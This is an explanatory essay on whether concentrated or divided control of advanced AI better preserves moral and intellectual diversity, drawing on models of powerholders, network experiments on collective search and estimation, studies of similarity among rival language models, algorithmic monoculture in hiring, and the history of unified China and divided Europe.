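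Majority rule can also stop good trades by banning something that only a minority values. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the ban in most rich countries on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which are arguably the best goods money can buy if pleasure is all that matters. A government that protected moral trade would therefore need enough power to prevent threats, but not to ban whatever the majority disliked. Trade also needs somebody to represent each set of values, so it may fail if only a few people hold power. Early lock-in could also rule out the best deals before anyone had thought of them.

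### Testing the assumptions

The best number of powerholders depends heavily on how common bodhisattvas are. Forethought estimates this by multiplying three guesses:

- 0.1% to 50% of people have a strong enough commitment to doing good;
- 10% to 50% of those people would reflect in the right way;
- 1% to 100% of those who did would start from the right intuitions.

The result is somewhere between one person in a million and one in four. If bodhisattvas and rivals each made up a quarter of the population, ten powerholders would bring the expected value to almost 0.5, the maximum possible with any number of powerholders. If each made up one in a million, 10,000 powerholders would bring it to only 0.01, and it would take several million to get close to 0.5.

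The ratio of bodhisattvas to rivals may matter even more than the number of powerholders. A rough guess by MacAskill and Moorhouse implies that about one person in ten would always want more resources, for selfish or unselfish reasons. If nearly all of those people were rivals and one person in 10,000 was a bodhisattva, the expected value could never rise above about 0.001, and thirty powerholders would be enough to almost reach that limit. Changing who held power would then be much more useful than changing how many people held it. A selection process that made bodhisattvas ten times as common would raise the limit about tenfold.

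The models also treat people's values as independent. If 10,000 powerholders belonged to 100 close-knit groups, and everyone within a group had the same values, there would be only 100 independent chances of finding a bodhisattva, and the expected value would be 0.01 instead of 0.43. Forethought considers this problem especially serious when there are few powerholders, since people who seize power together are likely to be colleagues with similar backgrounds. A project with thousands of staff could therefore have very little moral diversity if it hired people for their shared sense of mission.

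The formula also measures value by one morality. Rivals could use it too, with p and q swapped, and in the original example they would get the same results. If Bodhisattvas and rivals did not know who would end up in charge, they could therefore agree that 10,000 powerholders were better than one. A person who expected to be the dictator would not have this reason to share power.

The number of powerholders would hardly matter if everybody would eventually reach the same correct values. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against expecting this in *Convergence and Compromise*, although a surprising number of people who read drafts thought that even a dictator would have a good chance of working out what was right and doing it. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different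 values have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two people who wanted to create as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences were best and which kinds of mind should have them.

Moral diversity could also have value that the formula leaves out. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes an argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that society benefits when people care intensely about different things, such as curing cancer, helping the homeless and protesting against unjust governments. A few people's unusual moral ideas may also turn out to be advances. Apart from these practical benefits, if a variety of moral outlooks is good in itself, a universe run entirely by bodhisattvas would lack something valuable, even though it would score a perfect 1 in the model.

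## Experiments on groups that search together or apart

In simulations of group search, agents copy and explore by fixed rules, but people may not. Researchers have therefore put volunteers into networks, given them problems where each answer has a known score, and varied who could see whose answers.

### A map and a medicine

In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16 people. The players searched a two-dimensional map for the highest-scoring spot. The map had several peaks of different heights, so a player who made only small improvements could get stuck on a low one. The better-connected groups did better, although Lazer and Friedman's simulation had suggested that slow networks, where each person has few contacts, would eventually win on such a problem.

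Derex and Boyd (2016) point out in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* that players could jump from any spot on this map to any other. If everyone had settled on a low peak, one player's lucky jump could still find a higher one, and a well-connected group would soon learn of it. Settling too early therefore did these groups little harm.

Derex and Boyd designed a game with two paths of discovery, in which leaving one path for the other was hard. Players mixed three ingredients at a time into a remedy for a virtual virus, and each mixture earned a score. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 mixtures, two of which unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Mixtures with A1 could unlock A2 and then A3, and B1 led likewise to B2 and B3. To go further, players had to combine A3 with B3.

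The players were 144 students in Montpellier, in groups of six, and each student had 72 attempts. In half the groups, everyone saw the other five players' results after each attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three attempts before returning to their own.

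| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Found B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Found both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients went on to combine them. All seven were partly connected groups, and the chance of that would have been about 1 in 440 if the connections had made no difference.

The fully connected groups failed because their members copied success so quickly that they converged prematurely, though nobody had ordered them to. Players adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts almost 70% of the time, so the whole group was soon working on the same path. Trying the other path meant accepting lower scores for a while. These groups made their best remedy after 35 attempts on average, and then stayed with it for the rest of the game.

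Separation did not guarantee variety either. In three of the partly connected groups, all three pairs took the same path and had nothing to combine. This is about what one would expect by chance, since three pairs choosing independently between two equally attractive paths will all choose the same one a quarter of the time. With five pairs, that would happen only one time in sixteen. In two other groups, the pairs began on different paths but all switched to whichever was doing better after the visits. Rival AI developers who watched one another closely could converge in the same way.

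Derex and Boyd built the game so that the best remedies needed ingredients from both paths, so variety was bound to be useful. Their result shows that people can lose useful variety by copying one another, but it doesn't show how often real problems have this structure. They argue that many technologies do, such as the wheelbarrow, which combines a lever with a wheel. They also note that learning a recipe in their game took no effort. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups may forget skills and invent things more slowly, so some contact is probably better than none.

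An experiment built around a data science competition gives similar results on a task closer to AI research. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports that groups with inefficient communication networks beat those with efficient ones in every trial. The groups with inefficient networks found better solutions, and their members' solutions were also better on average.

People may converge even when it brings them no benefit. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked people to guess numbers and showed them their neighbours' guesses and scores. In one experiment, members of a group tended to settle on similar solutions even though a different one was just as good. Such convergence does no harm if only the score matters, but it is a loss to anyone who values different ways of life for their own sake.

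### How long they have and whom they copy

Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups led until the pairs began to exchange visits. If the game had ended after 36 attempts, sharing everything would have looked like the better policy. Developers who had to fix a dangerous flaw within weeks might therefore do best to pool everything they knew, even if the same policy would hold back research that took decades.

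The better arrangement also depends on whether a group needs one excellent answer or many good ones. *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) reports that people who influence one another find better solutions on average, because they can copy, but their best solution is worse than if they had worked alone, because they explore less. The best solution matters most for a vaccine that any factory can make, while the average may matter more for teachers who each run their own classroom. Bernstein and colleagues recommend alternating between contact and separation, as Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups did.

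Whom people copy may explain more of the disagreement. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, when members adopt the solution that most others propose, well-connected networks do better, but when members copy the best performer, less connected networks do better. A likely reason is that a new leader can draw everyone in a well-connected group away from their own ideas at once. People who follow the majority adopt a solution only after it has won several supporters, which leaves more time for alternatives. AI developers seem to pay most attention to whoever leads the benchmarks. If so, the finding suggests they would gain from sharing less.

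### What happens when people see one another's guesses

A group can reach a good estimate that none of its members found, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. This effect is usually called the wisdom of crowds. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested whether it survives when people learn what others think. Helbing, who later warned of a "diversity collapse", co-wrote the paper.

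In one experiment, 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answered six questions such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's individual answers for others, and none of the others' answers for the rest.

When students saw other people's answers, their guesses moved closer together, but the group's estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, and sometimes outside it, so anyone who consulted the group would have been more easily misled. The students nevertheless became more confident. A government that asked twelve advisers who had all read one another's reports might mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

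Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that relates a group's error to its diversity:

(error of the average)² = average of (individual error)² − variance of the guesses.

If the variance falls and the error of the average stays the same, the individual errors must have fallen on average. For example, suppose the true number is 230 and three people guess 100, 200 and 300. Their average guess is 200, and their average error is 77. After talking, they guess 180, 200 and 220. The average guess is still 200, but the average error is now only 30. The two people who were furthest from the truth gained by listening, but an outsider who looks at the new range of guesses would wrongly rule out 230.

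Influence therefore did not simply make these students less wise. The finding also surprised other researchers. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier work by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback, given as statistics or arguments, had improved accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues found that the harm was smaller on easier questions and among people more confident in their answers.

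### One person in the middle

In that experiment, everyone who received information had the same access to it. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) compared networks with and without a centre, so their experiment is one of the most relevant to the dispute over central control. They recruited people online to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Each person guessed once alone and then revised the guess twice.

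In 13 decentralised networks of 40 people, everyone saw the average guess of four others. In another 13 networks of 40, one randomly chosen person was at the centre. The other 39 saw only that person's guess, while the person at the centre saw the average of theirs. Eight more groups of 40 revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's. The table shows the error of each group's average, measured in standard deviations of the first guesses.

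| Type of group | Error at first | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, centre pulls towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, centre pulls away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The decentralised groups improved in 12 of 13 trials, even though their guesses became much more alike. They improved because people whose first guesses were more accurate tended to change them less. When everyone has the same number of contacts, these people gradually pull the others towards the truth. In a centralised group, the person at the centre has far more influence than anyone else, whether or not their guess is accurate.

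The central person could help the group without being very accurate. If the group's average was 500 and the truth was 600, a central person who guessed 900 would be further off than the group but would still pull its average in the right direction. By this measure, the central person helped on 30 of 57 tasks and did harm on the other 27, only slightly better than chance. This is unsurprising, because Becker and colleagues chose the central people at random, and a person's accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted their accuracy on another.

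A superintelligence would not be a random choice of centre. On the averages in the table, a centralised network would beat a decentralised one if its centre moved the group towards the right answer more than about 61% of the time. This figure is rough, because a better centre would also change the size of the gains and losses, but a very able AI system could easily exceed it when counting sweets. The experiment is better evidence against giving one ordinary person or committee so much influence than against relying on a superior adviser. It also shows that when the adviser is wrong, the group follows it and ends up worse off than before.

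The decentralised groups reduced their error by only about a ninth. Lorenz and colleagues also saw a slight fall in group error, which they attributed partly to the average they happened to show the students. In both experiments, people's guesses became much more alike and the group's accuracy changed little, so the experiments differ more in their conclusions than in their results.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the network's structure alone could not predict the outcome, which also depended on how people's first guesses were distributed. If most people guess too low and a few guess far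 too high, moving towards the average may bring most of them closer to the truth. The same move could do harm if the average is further off than the typical guess.

*The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* argues that a central structure can also help when people have to explore, but only if the centre and everyone else influence each other. By that reasoning, a central AI project that learned from its users could do better than one that only gave them advice.

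### When some of the members are machines

Experiments with groups of AI agents are especially relevant because AI may do much of the research on superintelligence. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reviews several recent ones. In one, by Shiiku and colleagues (2026), each member of a network chose a neighbour's story and rewrote it, and this was repeated over many generations. Networks of only AI agents began with the most varied stories and the highest ratings for creativity. But their stories then converged and became less varied than those of networks that mixed people with AI.

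The AI agents kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved the characters and the thread of the plot. Discarding old material may not add variety when all the agents are the same model, because each may replace it with what that model most readily produces, and the stories then reflect the model's tendencies. People who keep an unusual character prevent this. Networks that combined different AI models, such as GPT and Claude, also gained some of the benefit, which is modest evidence for having more than one developer.

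In an experiment on collective search by Li and colleagues (2026), AI models working without people settled on a single strategy in 99% of rounds, while people explored widely, according to Youngblood and colleagues. Groups in which people and models took turns scored higher than all-human or all-AI groups. These mixed groups also kept more variety than the all-AI groups, but this does not mean that adding AI to a group of people made it more varied.

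AI can introduce ideas that people would almost never have. Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) placed three AI agents in the first generation of a chain of players. The agents used a counterintuitive strategy that only 1 in 600 people had found alone, and it persisted through four later generations made up only of people. A single central AI could spread useful discoveries this way. Whether this made society more varied would depend on how many older strategies people gave up.

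Results look worse when many people consult the same system separately. Meincke and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Those who worked without AI all had different ideas, but 94% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with others. Nine ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that each user's own list of ideas was about as varied with ChatGPT as with another tool, but different users' ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. Users would therefore have trouble noticing the problem from their own work.

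Youngblood and colleagues object that studies like these cannot show what happens as ideas pass from one person to another, because the studies pool the work of people who never met. This is fair, but a society in which everyone privately asked the same system for advice would resemble these experiments.

Errors can also grow as they pass between people and machines. Glickman and Sharot (2025) trained an AI system on slightly biased human judgements, 53% of which leaned one way. The system leaned that way 65% of the time. New participants who interacted with it went from leaning that way 50% of the time to 61%, while a chain of only people did not amplify the bias. Believing that a partner was an AI was enough to make people conform more. If everybody used the same system, no unaffected group would remain whose answers could reveal the change.

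A machine at the centre can also make a group less rigid. Shirado and Christakis (2017) had people play a game in which each player had to choose a different colour from all their neighbours but could see only those neighbours. Groups often got stuck, and bots that sometimes chose at random helped them escape, but only if the bots were in central positions and the randomness was slight. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that a central authority could deliberately create some variety, though these bots, unlike such an authority, had no power to protect.

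### Carrying the results over to AI developers

When researchers assign people to networks at random, they can be fairly sure that a difference in results comes from the connections and not from wealth, talent or culture. Comparisons between real countries or companies can't separate these causes as easily. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people copy too much on some problems, and that a badly chosen centre can worsen a group's judgement.

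None of these experiments compared one controller with several. The researchers set the goal, paid everyone by the same rule and decided who could see what. In Derex and Boyd's game, they in effect acted as a central authority by keeping the pairs apart for 36 attempts.

But a real authority might not be so patient. Suppose the head of a project could see after 20 attempts that one pair was well ahead. The head would be tempted to move the other four people onto that pair's path, but doing so would deprive the project of the second ingredient it would later need. The researchers didn't face this temptation, because they earned nothing from the players' scores and had fixed the schedule in advance.

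The players also learned within seconds how good a mixture was. Developers may wait years to find out whether a method for controlling AI works, and by then everything else they have built may depend on it. Slow feedback makes it harder to know which group to copy, so sharing would spread mistakes as well as discoveries. Citizens of a state also disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

A player who tried a bad mixture lost only a few points. If each new mixture had instead carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in the group, a group that tried 100 different mixtures would have had about a 10% chance of disaster, and one that tried 200 about an 18% chance. More varied exploration would then have been more dangerous, unless players could recognise a risky mixture and warn the other pairs before anyone tried it.

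## Whether today's competing AI systems are diverse

Several companies now compete to build the most capable AI, so researchers can check whether having many controllers produces variety. If it does, models from different companies should give different answers to open-ended questions and make different mistakes on questions with one right answer.

### Answers to open-ended requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests that have many good answers, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. They collected 26,070 such requests from real conversations with chatbots and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that make its choice of words fairly random.

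Each pair of answers got a similarity score from software that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Near-copies score close to 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as alike, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by rival companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81. Both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a set of phone cases.

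Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are a poor standard of comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a style and length, even if their ideas differ. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had similarity scores of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of same-model pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models do repeat themselves, but much less than the original comparison suggests. By the stricter standard, the least similar models may share little beyond the request they were answering.

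Some requests still produce similar answers across models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a metaphor about time, and 80% of the answers compared it to a river. The figure was 90% in answers from 43 of the models in the original research. Time is an extreme case, since it drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without a human comparison we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online, but dropped it because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

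The researchers did change the answers by telling the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid whatever most models would say. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not check the quality of the answers. A company could add such instructions without its users noticing, and a monopoly could do this as easily as a company with rivals.

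### Mistakes in common

Similarity between models does more harm when they make the same errors, because a second opinion helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
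|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM test results | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face test results | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on errors only slightly more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in the HELM results and 7 in the Hugging Face results. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Competition may therefore catch fewer mistakes than hoped, because the best systems may be the least able to correct one another.

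Random guessing is again a weak standard, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Many people who don't know the capital of Australia say Sydney without having copied one another. Questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose two models each get 95% of the easy questions on a test right and 45% of the hard ones, and the test is half easy and half hard. Each model is wrong on 30% of the test. Even if the models have nothing in common except that they find the same questions hard, both will be wrong on about 15% of it, compared with 9% if all the questions were equally hard.

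In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted the same two sets of results for question difficulty. Much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and some pairs even seemed slightly less alike than expected by chance. But researchers usually have to judge a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, questions about it will look hard, and the adjustment will hide the blind spot. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analysed alone, and their similarity appeared only when the analysis included other companies' models. Jo and colleagues cannot tell whether the models in the HELM results are independent or so alike that the method fails to detect it.

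Two systems may fail on the same questions because they share a blind spot or because the questions are hard. Either way, someone who consults both models in the example above for a second opinion gets no right answer to 15% of the questions. The cause matters for deciding what to do, because a new developer with different data might not share the existing companies' blind spot but would probably struggle with the hard questions too.

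These tests do not cover the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The newest models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested repeated themselves about as much as the older ones, so the problem was not improving on its own, at least up to that point.

### Why rivals build similar systems

Nobody knows how much each possible cause contributes to the similarity between models, partly because companies keep their training methods secret. One obvious cause is that developers train on much the same internet text. This can't be the whole explanation, because models' output is less varied than the text they learn from. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) found that models wrote only positive reviews of books that had divided human reviewers. The human reviews contained about 85,000 different words, while those from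 two older models never contained more than 34,000, even at the most random settings.

Much of the narrowing probably happens when developers tune a model on people's ratings. They often use a reward model, a second AI system trained to predict those ratings. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers. The reward models predicted the average rating less well when the answers were about equally good, and when people disagreed about them. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will push the main model towards that answer every time. Rival companies that use similar reward models could then end up with models that tend to give the same answers.

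Companies may also copy one another by accident. The internet now contains a lot of AI-written text, and a developer that collects it trains partly on its rivals' output. Jiang and colleagues mention this and shared data sources as possible reasons for the similarity between companies, but they did not test either explanation.

Competition for the same customers and rankings could make AI systems even more alike, much as competing firms can all choose the same promising research project. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that the main benchmarks score single models. A developer would have no ranking to top with a system that was mediocre alone but excellent at finding other systems' mistakes.

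Some of this similarity is a sign of quality. Wu and colleagues found that code written by models was more likely to be efficient than the code in their training data, and when a question has one correct answer, such as a sum, AI systems should agree. Similarity is harmful when models all give a narrow range of answers to questions that have several good ones, or when they make the same mistakes.

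### Two firms and one algorithm

A shared system can make decisions worse even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

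Suppose the pool contains one outstanding candidate and many ordinary ones. A recruiter spots the outstanding candidate 50% of the time, and the algorithm 70%. A recruiter or algorithm that misses this person ranks them near the bottom. The table shows the chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
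| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, firm 2 its recruiter | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both use it and end up worse off than if neither had. Separate recruiters can each spot people the other missed, but firms that share an algorithm miss the same people.

If the algorithm were right 80% of the time, sharing it would beat using two recruiters. Two equally accurate algorithms from different AI companies would do better still, unless they made all the same mistakes.

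Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for recruiters of any accuracy, some more accurate algorithm would have this harmful effect. Their theorem requires two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must still be better on average than that list's second choice. And a firm that chooses second must do better when the firm before it is less accurate.

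The theorem does not give the size of the loss, but *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that it is limited. The best possible arrangement is worth at most twice as much as the one that self-interested firms settle on, however many firms and algorithms there are. This holds if the firms agree on what makes a good candidate and each ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. The authors find this reassuring, although losing half the value would still be serious. In the example above, the firms lose less than a fifth of the value.

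### One supplier for many employers

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs and 20 language models. In one test, up to 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different models, about 20% got no interview, though some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable. If every firm had used the same model, 75% would have got no interview. Using the latest models from several companies was only slightly worse for applicants than using models picked at random.

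In another test, each firm could hire one person. Of the arrangements that used AI, a single shared model was the worst at getting the best applicants hired, and the latest models from five companies were the best. However, the applicants who found jobs were happier with their employers under the single model, because every firm wanted the same people, who could then choose between firms.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a similar pattern in real decisions. They studied pymetrics, a company that used computer games to screen applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. It recommended against 42% of applications on average. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, that would have happened to about one person in 6,000.

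Part of this gap must come from differences between applicants, since someone who is poor at the games will do badly with many employers. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with earlier work in which researchers sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American firms, and rejections looked almost independent. But those applicants probably differed from one another less than real ones do.

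The pymetrics case also shows how one supplier can preserve some variety. The company usually trained a separate model for each position, using the employer's own staff as examples of success. When Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through all the models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least one, including those who had been rejected everywhere they applied.

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models fell between those two extremes. They were alike, but they rarely all turned down the same person. Even rewording the instructions to a single model changed some of its decisions.

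### Science, writing and opinion

If AI systems are alike, the people who use them may become more alike too. Singer and Garzino Demo discuss the fear that AI will create "scientific monocultures", in which researchers study whatever AI handles well and believe they have considered everything. In 2026, Hao and colleagues found some evidence of this in a study of about 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published more and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not, but AI-assisted research covered a roughly 5% narrower range of topics.

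These findings are consistent with each other, since a crowded topic has more readers to cite each paper. The narrowing might continue, because a scientist who moved to a neglected topic could lose citations. But the scientists chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been more ambitious or working in more popular fields. The study also covers older kinds of machine learning, not only chatbots. AI is most useful where data are plentiful, and this would draw scientists to the same topics no matter how many companies supplied the AI.

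Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that writers who received story ideas from an AI system produced more creative stories on average, but the stories were more alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He reported the same year that people who wrote essays with a tuned language model produced less varied work, while an untuned model did not have this effect. This supports the idea that tuning is largely responsible for the loss of variety.

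Later experiments have had mixed results. Studies of people who brainstormed with ChatGPT found that different users came up with similar ideas. But in a 2025 experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, people who saw many AI-written ideas before offering their own produced more varied ideas as a group, although their ideas were no more creative. One possible reason is that these people still had to think of something themselves, while people who brainstorm with a chatbot can accept what it offers.

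AI can also change what people think. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media was good for society, using a writing assistant that secretly favoured one side. Their texts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side. Assistants with opposite leanings would have moved people's opinions further apart, so the effect on diversity depends on whether rival products lean the same way. Earlier research that Schaeffer and colleagues cite found that language models over-represent some groups' opinions. If all the popular models over-represent the same groups, choosing between companies will do little to increase the representation of other groups' opinions.

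### The missing comparison

Competition has not guaranteed diversity, but a monopoly might have produced even less. In Jiang and colleagues' results, a model's answers usually resembled each other more than they resembled a different model's, so some of the present variety would disappear if everyone had to use one existing model. In Kim and colleagues' job market, several similar models also produced better results for firms than one did.

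Neither result shows what a monopoly would do, because a monopoly could offer more than one model. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which every firm used models from a single company, and that market excluded only slightly more applicants than one with several suppliers. But the company had built its models while competing with others. Without rivals, it might have stopped optimising for benchmarks and paid for more unusual designs, or it might have saved money by selling everyone the same model.

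A fair test would compare one developer with several that had the same total budget, computing power and customers. Researchers would measure how often the systems failed together, and follow users for years to see whether their work and opinions became more alike. Nobody has made this comparison, and no AI company has had the market to itself long enough to allow it. Researchers could get closer by comparing hospitals that all use one supplier's diagnostic system with similar hospitals that use systems from different suppliers. They would need to check how the hospitals chose their suppliers, since those that agreed to share a system may already have been more alike.

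## Historical evidence from states, monopolies and state research projects

No company has had sole control of advanced AI, but single controllers have ruled empires, owned industries and directed whole fields of research. Their histories cover decades or centuries, much longer than any laboratory game. However, central control was not randomly assigned in these cases, so most comparisons with divided control have rival explanations.

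### Divided Europe and unified China

China has been a single empire for much of the past two thousand years, while nobody since the fall of Rome has united a large part of Europe for more than a few decades. Several historians, including Eric Jones in *The European Miracle* (1981) and Joel Mokyr in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), have argued that this difference helps to explain why modern industry began in Europe. Walter Scheidel argued in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe gained because no one rebuilt the Roman Empire.

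Because Europe was politically divided, people whose ruler persecuted or ignored them could move to another ruler's territory. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, many Huguenots took their skills to England, Prussia and the Dutch Republic. Rulers had a reason to tolerate such people, since a king who drove out his best craftsmen lost tax revenue and might lose the next war as a result. In a unified China, a scholar who displeased the emperor had few comparable places to go.

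A common example is Columbus, who was turned down by the king of Portugal but eventually found a sponsor in Spain. China's Ming emperors sent large fleets across the Indian Ocean until 1433. When the court ended the voyages, there was no other Chinese ruler to continue them. The geographer Jared Diamond wrote that in China "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation".

Portugal's experts had good reason to refuse Columbus, because he badly underestimated the distance to Asia and would probably have died at sea if America had not been in the way. He could ask several rulers, so his mistaken plan had several chances of being approved, as in the unilateralist's curse. The voyage made Spain rich but was a catastrophe for the people already living in the Americas.

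Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, collect figures on how much the two regions differed.

| | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Political unity | One authority for 1,008 of the years from AD 0 to 1800 | 37 states in 600, 61 in 900, 114 in 1300 |
| Tax per person in 1750 | 11.8 grams of silver | 58.0 grams of silver |
| The same tax as a share of bare subsistence | 6% | 27% |
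| Wars before 1750 with over 5 million deaths | 5 | 2 |

"Unified China and Divided Europe" traces China's unity and Europe's fragmentation to the direction of attack. China's major invaders came from the steppe to its north, while Europe faced Vikings, Magyars, Arabs and others from several sides. In the paper's model, a continent is a line one unit long, and an army of size M has strength M − βt² at a distance t from its capital, where β is the rate at which power fades with distance. Before railways, it faded very quickly. The eleventh-century Chinese scholar Shen Kuo calculated that a soldier needed one porter for a march of 18 days and three for a march of 31.

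As an invented example, let β be 4, let an army of size M cost M², and suppose that a strength of 1 at the frontier keeps invaders out. If both ends of the line are under threat, an empire with its capital in the middle needs an army of 2, which costs 4. Two states, each with its capital a quarter of the way in from its own end, need armies of 1.25, which together cost about 3.1, so division is cheaper. If only one end is under threat, the empire can put its capital there and needs an army that costs only 1. A state that held only half the line would have the same army cost but half the taxpayers to fund it. This fits the location of China's capitals, since Beijing and Changan, both near the northern frontier, served for more than 80% of the years of unified rule.

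To test the model, Ko and colleagues used records of about 2,000 years of attacks on China. In the long run, each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher chance that China was unified. Unity might have influenced the attacks, so they also ran a test based on droughts and floods, which affected how often nomads raided. That test gave an estimate of about 20 percentage points, but they treat it with caution because bad weather could also have affected China's unity directly. These results help explain why China unified, but they don't measure how unity affected invention.

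Ko and colleagues conjecture that China may have repeatedly lost techniques it would otherwise have built on when its population collapsed, because craft knowledge existed mostly in people's heads. An empire without equal neighbours can spend less on its army, so taxes stay low and the population grows quickly in peacetime, but more of its territory is exposed to invaders than in rival states that overspend on arms. China's population fell by about 30 million between 1223 and 1292, around the Mongol conquest, and perhaps by another quarter when the Mongols' own dynasty collapsed. After the fall of Rome, Europe had only one collapse on a continental scale, the Black Death.

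Old population figures are unreliable, especially in a crisis, when a collapsing empire stops counting its people properly and its records exaggerate the loss. Official records show China's population falling from over 50 million to 7 million in the third century, but a modern estimate puts the low point at 23 million. The pattern of wars still fits the conjecture. China fought less often than Europe, which was constantly at war, but suffered more of the deadliest wars because a whole empire could fall at once.

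Europe's division into competing states did serious harm. The Thirty Years' War killed people on the scale of the worst wars in China, and Europeans paid several times as much tax as people in China did, much of it to fund armies. These states also conquered and enslaved people on other continents, which comparisons limited to Europe and China leave out.

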